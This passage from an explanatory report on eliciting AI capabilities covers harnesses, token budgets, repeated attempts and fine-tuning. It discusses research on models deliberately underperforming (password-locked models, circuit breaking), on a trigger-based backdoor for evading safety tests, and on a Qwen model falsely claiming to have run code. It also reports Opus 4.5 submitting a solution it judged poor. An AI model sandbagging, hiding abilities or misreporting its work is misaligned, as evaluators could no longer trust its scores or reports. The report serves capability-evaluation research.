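| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The product harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did not measurably improve performance. Claude Code performed about as well as ReAct, and Codex probably did slightly worse than Triframe, although neither difference was statistically significant.

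The logs show some possible reasons. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered to do further work, although there was no user to reply. Codex and Claude Code are mainly for interactive use, in which a person checks the work and responds, but METR's tasks run without one. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. In several others, it used most of its limited queries on a script that did not print the answers.

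To check whether a shortage of tokens was the cause, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

The test may still have understated what both products can do. METR describes its connections to them as somewhat rough, and thinks that prompts telling the model not to give up early could moderately improve the results. It also tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for coding, although METR doubts that this model would have more than doubled the time horizon.

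Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but on METR's tasks Claude Code gave it no measurable gain over ReAct. Besides the difference in tasks, CORE-Agent seems to have suited the model badly, while ReAct mostly let it work in its own way, so a large gain from a new harness can mean that the old one was poor.

Studies from autumn 2026 also found that results depend on how the model and harness are paired. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of failures in tool-using agents, ran each family of models on 570 cases in its associated harness and in Inspect, a general-purpose evaluation framework. DeepSeek scored 4.4 percentage points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The results for Claude, GPT and Qwen did not clearly favor either. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that the best harness for Claude,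 GPT, GLM and DeepSeek changed from one benchmark to another, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

The choice of harness may matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* found that the advantage of complex harnesses over mini-SWE-agent on software tasks generally shrank with more capable models, though DeepSeek's models followed a different pattern. A strong model can do its own planning and often repair its own mistakes. However, ARC-AGI-3 shows that even a very strong model can't use information that the harness has deleted.

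### More teams, more harnesses

A single team may never find the best harness, because its members tend to share the same ideas. For example, Google DeepMind researchers reported a score of 29% in 2024 on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of high-school-level hacking exercises. Another group later reached 72% with a more specialised agent. At the end of 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used simple prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts at each exercise.

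The three groups used different models and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the rise from 29% to 95% doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. But the last group reached 95% without elaborate engineering. It did so within months of the 72% result, so 72% wasn't the limit of what language models could do on these exercises.

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025), also of Palisade Research, deliberately enlisted outside teams. They opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, one with about 400 teams and one with about 8,000, and offered a total of $7,500 in prizes. The entrants built or adapted their own agents. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of the first competition and the top 10% of the second.

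Competitions like these have two advantages over a test by one team. They test several independent harnesses on tasks that are new to everyone, and the human entrants provide a baseline with little extra work. Petrov and Volkov used that baseline to estimate that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to about an hour.

The trial did not compare the entrants with an in-house team that had the same models, tasks and budget, so it can't show that a competition finds better harnesses for the same money. Rankings also depend on who else enters, and a public contest is of little use for a confidential model or a task too dangerous to publish. Petrov and Volkov recommend prizes for elicitation as a complement to in-house work, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

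### Choosing a standard, provider's or purpose-built harness

To compare models, testers can run them in a standard harness and separately report results from each provider's own harness, as ARC Prize now plans to do. Readers can then see how much the standard harness may have held a model back.

If the claim is about the most a model can do, the provider's harness is a sensible starting point but not sufficient. METR's results show that a simple loop may do just as well, and a loop is easy to set up. Testers can run both on the tuning tasks with the model under test, read the failures and improve whichever did better. They should at least give the model the memory features it has in ordinary use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports the strongest-performing harness's success rate on the company's hardest tasks.

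A purpose-built harness is worth building when testers are worried about a specific task and a serious attacker would build one. For a narrow task such as finding memory errors in software, specialised tools may reveal abilities that no general harness does, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the people who build such a harness can easily put their own solutions into it, so testers should try it on held-out tasks before making claims about tasks it wasn't designed for.

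A harness with a lower overall score can still solve cases that the better one misses. In *From Evidence to Action*, Qwen's models solved 75 cases only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, counting a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. The overall difference is 16 of 570 cases, but an attacker who could use both harnesses and recognise success might solve 59 more cases than with Qwen Code alone. Some of those 59 results would probably have changed if the same harness had been rerun, so testers should try such reruns before attributing the extra successes to the second harness.

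Harnesses also use tokens at very different rates. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that the same model scored 57.8% on a terminal benchmark in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. A token budget that is more than enough for the first harness could cut off most runs in the second, so testers have to choose the harness and the budget together.

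## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

If the harness stops a model because its token budget has run out, the test records a failure, even if the model was one step from finishing. To find out whether it would have succeeded, testers have to let it continue and decide for how long. Published results often omit the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI checked 61 sources that report scores on well-known benchmarks and found none stated in 42 of them.

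### AISI's experiment with larger budgets

To see what tests with ordinary budgets miss, McFadyen and colleagues gave much larger budgets to six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models worked on tasks from Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a language model scores against criteria written by doctors). The researchers also reused AISI's results for a partly different set of models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One consists of 71 hacking exercises, and the other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network.

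In the main experiment, every model ran in the same basic agent loop, with three additions:

- A budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The cybersecurity tests had allowed 50 to 100 million.
- Compaction, which started once the working record exceeded 130,000 tokens.
- Resubmission. After submitting an answer, the model could keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. If three or more answers in a row amounted to the same thing, the attempt ended.

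The researchers ran each task under two feedback conditions, with five attempts in each. In one, the harness confirmed only that each answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, an attempt at a pass-or-fail task counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

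The table combines both conditions and averages the gains over the six models. The ± figures show the spread. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
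| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large, but they vary too much between models for the average to be a good guide to any one model. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, scores rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath for the same proportional increase in tokens, but the total gain looks negligible because the larger budget was only 37% above the usual one.

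AISI's blog post on this research, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much higher figure for software, reporting that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published tests allow roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The table starts from the top of each range, while the blog post starts near the bottom, and most of the improvement comes between those two starting points.

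AISI doesn't say whether the 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. The models ended up at about 66% on both benchmarks, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 percentage points. Either way, testers who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed much more than testers who used the top of the usual range.

### Reading a success curve

Testers don't need a separate experiment for every budget. They can run each attempt with the largest budget they can afford and note how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The cumulative success curve is then

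$$y(t) = \frac{\text{attempts that succeeded within } t \text{ tokens}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The curve can only rise or stay flat. If it is still rising at the cap, which is the largest budget tested, more tokens would probably have produced more successes. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

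Suppose a model has solved 57% of tasks by 5 million tokens and 60% by 10 million. The slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat a curve as flat if its slope is below 1, meaning the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 percentage points.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model's curve had flattened by 16,000 tokens.

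When a benchmark has few tasks, whether a curve counts as flat can depend on a single attempt. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 attempts, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which makes the slope 5.5. If that attempt had failed, the curve would have counted as flat. Testers with small benchmarks should therefore check the number of late successes as well as the slope.

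A curve may also flatten because of the protocol. A limit on turns or time can stop attempts before they use their tokens, and a poor harness can make the extra tokens useless. In AISI's experiment without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where it ended 66%. On HealthBench it ended all of them, so none used up the 10 million tokens allowed. The flat HealthBench curve shows that models in this harness soon ran out of new answers, but not what they could have done with 10 million tokens if prompted to try another approach.

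Using the score partway through a long attempt as the score for a smaller budget can also exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, because a model that knows it has 1 million tokens may plan differently and submit earlier than one that expects 10 million. For this reason, METR (2026) recommends in a note on measures of ability that testers tell models their budget and the scoring rule, though it says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. Testers can check for the effect by running a few tasks with the smaller budget and telling the model its limit.

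### Longer tasks need larger budgets

The right budget depends heavily on the length of the task. AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. The relationship was roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^b, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

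If a task takes a person twice as long, a model therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those numbers grow too fast to fit the formula. Because b is at most 1, an hour-long task should need no more than 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

The estimate is also biased because it includes only tasks that some model solved within its budget, which leaves out the tasks that need the most tokens. Testers can use it to identify a budget that is far too small, but not to confirm that a budget is large enough.

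A model may use more tokens because a task is larger, not because it is working less efficiently. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the model's cost with what a human would charge, to separate doing a larger task from spending more on the same task. A fixed token budget for every task doesn't account for this difference and is tightest on the longest tasks.

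The Last Ones shows how much a fixed token budget can understate what models can do. The model has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between computers, to extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

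AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

The Last Ones is a single task, but AISI saw a similar effect on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Single attempts were fairly cheap, at about $10 on average and always less than $60, but repeating many tasks several times is expensive.

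These results may not apply to all software work, since a larger budget made little difference to Opus 4.5 when METR tested it in Claude Code.

### Newer models gain more, on some benchmarks

A token budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the trend was weak or absent.

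The newer models did better mostly because they solved tasks that earlier ones couldn't and succeeded more often on tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparisons use six models for each of the main benchmarks, and newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training.

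A fixed budget can still distort estimates of how quickly AI is improving. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 to 14 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had used the smaller budget to estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

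Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated that with a budget of 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on hacking tasks that take experts about three hours (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). AISI's results suggest that a larger budget would have raised that estimate considerably.

A small budget can still be reasonable for comparing models. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without its 2.5-million-token cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons.

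### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Testers can also spend a budget on more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

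To estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded, evaluators normally use

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The first formula, with p = 0.1, would give 41%, because it underestimates on average. Evaluators estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

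Rare successes are easy to miss. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, all five attempts in a test will fail about 90% of the time. Testers would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and few can run that many on every task.

Some tasks need more attempts than others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task when the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, it cut the planned number of attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because testers may be looking for a single rare success. The trials used questions that models can answer quickly, so AISI has not yet shown similar reductions on agent tasks that use millions of tokens each.

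### Cost per success

An attacker may care less about the success rate than about the price of a success. If each attempt costs C dollars and the attacker keeps trying until one works, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, and

$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{C}{p}$$

At $50 per attempt and a 2% success rate, each success costs $2,500 on average. Many attackers could afford that, even though a score of 2% looks close to failure. But an attacker with exactly $2,500 could make 50 attempts and would have only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

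Cost per success also depends on when testers cut off each attempt. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and a model makes 100 attempts at a group of tasks.

| Token cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| 10 million | 20 | $900 | $45 |
| 50 million | 30 | $3,850 | $128 |

A very small token cap ends almost every attempt too early, while a very large one means most of the money goes on attempts that went wrong much earlier. AISI and Irregular found this U-shaped cost curve on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests that its lowest point can help testers choose a budget.

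That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor choice for measuring the most a model can do. In the example, the cheapest cap misses a third of the successes. If some of those tasks always take more than 10 million tokens, no number of attempts at that cap will solve them.

### When more attempts don't help

The formula for pass@k overestimates success if testers use an average success rate for tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model scores 2% on 100 tasks because it always solves two of them and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts at each task, it will still have solved only two, whereas the formula predicts about 87. Attempts at the same task can also fail together because of a shared cause, such as a missing tool or a false assumption that the model makes every time.

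In a real attack, earlier failures can reduce the chance of later success, because a failed login may lock an account or a clumsy intrusion may alert the defenders. Most tests give the model a fresh copy of the target for every attempt, so their pass@k scores apply to an attacker who can practise unnoticed, for example on a private copy of the software.

More attempts also help little if nobody can recognise the correct answer. If about two of an attacker's 100 answers are right, picking one at random still gives only about a 2% chance of success. METR cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But where no program could check the answers, the usual ways of choosing one, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

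Checking answers also costs money. If an expert charges $200 to examine each answer, the $50 attempt costs $250 in total, and the expected cost per success rises from $2,500 to $12,500.

The scoring program has to be very accurate too. If it wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, N attempts at an impossible task will produce at least one apparent success with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. If f is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader for Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger models and found one wrongly accepted answer in 2,186. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce a false success less than 5% of the time. They also removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option.

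### One long attempt or several short ones

With a fixed total budget, more attempts mean fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. The average rose from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, and by about 3 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

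The HealthBench score rose from 50% to 78%, but this gain is less trustworthy. The grader often scored answers much higher or lower than two stronger models did, and the highest-scoring of ten attempts is more likely to be one that it overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions, which would be true of an ordinary average but not of a best-of-ten score.

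Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

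Even strong models may eventually do better by starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. These problems have no perfect answer, and a program scores every submission. To combine the different scoring scales, the researchers used Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds.

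Elo also gives a simple benchmark for repeated attempts. Suppose one team makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m, and each keeps its best result. Every attempt has the same chance of being the best of all n + m, so the first team wins with probability n/(n + m), which is odds of n to m. Its advantage is therefore

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any problem. If giving a single attempt ten times as many tokens adds more than that, continuing the attempt is better than starting new ones. Liu and colleagues found that agents often gained points faster than this at smaller token budgets, but all four gained them more slowly by the largest budgets.

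On one packing puzzle, they divided 100 million tokens among three attempts, based on the point where the agent's gains fell to this rate. The best of the three was 264 points ahead of one long attempt, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time, and 355 points ahead of ten short ones. Three attempts won't be the right number in general, because this is only one puzzle and its scoring program makes it easy to pick the best result.

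The two studies are compatible, since Liu and colleagues used larger budgets than McFadyen and colleagues did in their main experiment. Testers who want the most from a fixed budget can first use the tuning tasks to find where a single attempt stops improving quickly, then use the rest of the budget for fresh attempts. For tasks that no model has solved, they won't know where that point is, so they should let at least some attempts run as long as the budget allows.

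### Telling the model when it is right

Oracle feedback can raise a score considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points, respectively. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the models eventually succeeded.

The condition without feedback is also more generous than it sounds, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

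Each way of scoring therefore assumes something different about the person using the model.

| What counts as success | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|
| The final answer is correct, without feedback | Accept what the model delivers |
| Any answer is correct, without feedback | Pick out the correct answer afterwards |
| Any answer is correct, with feedback | Check each answer while the model is working |

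Evaluators can legitimately give a model feedback during a test if a real user, such as an attacker, would have it too. A hacker can usually see whether a stolen password works or an exploit has opened a connection, so it is realistic for AISI to tell models when they have completed a hacking exercise. Similarly, mathematicians can check a formal proof by computer, and programmers can measure whether their code runs faster.

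It is harder to justify on Humanity's Last Exam, where anyone who could reliably grade the answers would seldom need the model. SWE-Bench Pro is somewhere in between. A programmer can run tests on a repair, but the oracle reveals whether the repair passes the benchmark's own tests, which may catch mistakes the programmer's tests would miss.

For some dangerous tasks, feedback is slow and expensive. Someone trying to grow a virus may learn that a protocol was wrong only after weeks of laboratory work. Testers can imitate this by limiting how often the model gets feedback. If an attacker could run only two experiments, the harness could return verdicts on the model's first two answers and none after that.

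## Training the model on the task to reveal what it can do

A harness that tells the model whether its answer was right changes only the text the model reads next. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model can use the same feedback to change its weights, and the improvement may carry over to tasks the model hasn't attempted.

### Learning from demonstrations and from scores

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers from an expert or another model. For a task x and a demonstrated answer y, the training program calculates a loss:

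$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ would write that answer. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After many such steps, the model is more likely to write answers like the demonstrated ones.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score answers, but no demonstrations. The model attempts the tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a simple version called expert iteration, testers keep the best attempts, fine-tune the model on them as if they were demonstrations, and repeat with the improved model. Because the answers come from the model, it can learn methods that no person would have demonstrated.

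Both approaches can reach abilities that prompting misses. Prompting requires the tester to guess what is holding the model back, while training only requires them to supply good work or recognise it. Redwood Research argues that supervised training should remove deliberate underperformance quickly, much as it removes refusals, because "do not hold back" is a simple rule that a model can learn from few examples.

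Testers still need a good harness, and a held-out set becomes essential because a model can memorise the answers to its training tasks.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Researchers can check whether training recovers everything a model can do only if they already know the model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark for full recovery.

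In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The other main tests covered mathematics problems, explanations of mistakes in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers used separate problems for locking the models, unlocking them and measuring the result.

With good demonstrations, unlocking a model took very little data. On tasks that required long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred, perhaps because the letter of the correct option carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others. When a model had both programming and mathematics locked, demonstrations from one subject helped unlock the other, even if the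 two had different passwords.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations fell short in three situations:

- The demonstrator was weak. Answers from Llama 7B raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level, but often left them far below their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
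- The model could not imitate the demonstrations well. On code critiques, even good demonstrations never brought it up to its score with the password.
- The training problems came from a domain that the lock didn't cover. Training on these was not an effective way to unlock the others.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds of expert iteration, each time training the model on the best 64 of 640 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code critiques. It did worse on mathematics because a model imitating Pythia-1B seldom found a correct solution to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning could not unlock it. Combining reinforcement learning with mediocre demonstrations often gave good results in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

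### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with other methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used ordinary password-locked models and others with an added defence called circuit breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. The tests were multiple-choice questions and a programming task.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could reveal the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions with either prompting or fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

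Le and colleagues then showed that steering had failed partly because of the technique used. They measured the model's activations when it answered honestly, then set the locked model's activations to match along one direction in a few layers, instead of adding a pattern to them. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the setting was about 61% of the way from the locked value to the honest one, then rose sharply, so a smaller adjustment would have seemed useless.

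The new method recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two password-locked versions of Mistral that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% in their locked version of Gemma. It recovered 94% to 101% in eleven locked models that Le and colleagues built themselves, where it matched fine-tuning. It failed on a model with circuit breaking, which diverted the activity again after each fixed edit.

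Le and colleagues' method needs a few examples of the model working honestly, and an evaluator may have none. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a variant that needs only correct answers. With 40 correct answers, the variant raised the average accuracy of six locked models on easy science questions from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and models without a lock scored 92%. Fine-tuning is therefore still the better default for anyone who can change the weights.

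### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Locked models are most informative when a method fails on them, because a method that can't recover a known ability shouldn't be trusted much elsewhere. A success is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locks may depend on one simple rule, while an ability in a real model may be hidden in more complicated ways. They had also trained most of their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. And the weak answers were imitations of strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

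The science questions in *Activation Flow* have four options, so a model that guessed would score 25%, and one that scores 5% must be using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. A model that fails because the prompt doesn't lead it to use its knowledge may be harder to unlock.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these concerns with small models on a toy task, in which the models applied a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, while others learned it later through fine-tuning. The first group did eventually unlock, but needed two to four times as many examples as the second.

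Redwood Research points out that researchers can test recovery only up to a level of performance they have already observed, and that better locks can't remove this limit. If a model has an ability nobody has seen, there is no known score to compare the result against.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Testers know that a password-locked model already has the ability they are looking for, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. If fine-tuning on 500 problems raises an ordinary model's score from 20% to 60%, the training may have revealed an existing skill, taught a new one, or done both.

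Redwood Research gives an example of training that would teach a model too much. A developer who wants to know whether a model could evade safety tests might train it to behave badly only when a prompt mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would be little evidence of what a model could do without the training. The developer could make the training tasks less like the test, but the training might then fail to remove whatever was limiting the model's performance.

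How much the distinction matters depends on the claim. If attackers can obtain the weights, a newly taught ability counts towards C(B) as long as the attackers can afford the training. If nobody outside the developer can fine-tune the model, the main concern is what it can already do. The amount of data needed also matters, because far more people can get an ability that one example can reveal than one that takes a large dataset to teach.

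The final score can't separate the two cases, but the speed of learning can help. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes in during training. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, then

$$\text{excess description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

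With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish with a loss of 0.3. Model A's loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops to 0.3, so its total is 5 × 1.7, or 8.5 bits. Model B improves steadily over 2,000 examples, so its total is about half of 2,000 × 1.7, or 1,700 bits. Although their final losses are the same, A probably had the ability already and B probably had to learn it.

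*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In some cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

Researchers can also limit how many parameters training may change. An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Because so few parameters have little room to store a complex new skill, the model probably had most of the ability already.

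How quickly a model learns a task doesn't prove whether it already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. Slow learning may be due to an inefficient training method or poor demonstrations.

A control can help show whether training revealed a behavior or taught it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for hidden habits rather than hidden abilities. Other researchers had found that one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had not found it lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model towards each behavior in turn, using a small set of added weights. When they updated only 5% of these weights, false claims about running code reached 64% of their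 level with full training, while the other two behaviors did not appear. When they updated all the added weights, the difference disappeared. Evaluators may therefore need to restrict training in this way to separate revealing from teaching, though they should not do so if they want the highest score.

Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with other techniques in a realistic audit. The method would also need new tests on capabilities, because they studied behaviors the models could already produce but produced at different rates.

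### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that a model could improve even when its rewards contained no information about which answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect scoring, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. This was about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

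Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. These results are reasons to doubt that Qwen already had most of the ability and that almost any training would bring it out.

Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer and can favor responses the model already tends to give. Qwen often writes its reasoning as code, which works well for mathematics, so strengthening that habit would raise its score.

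Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated calculations that could not have been in its earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards produced unstable results and little or no improvement.

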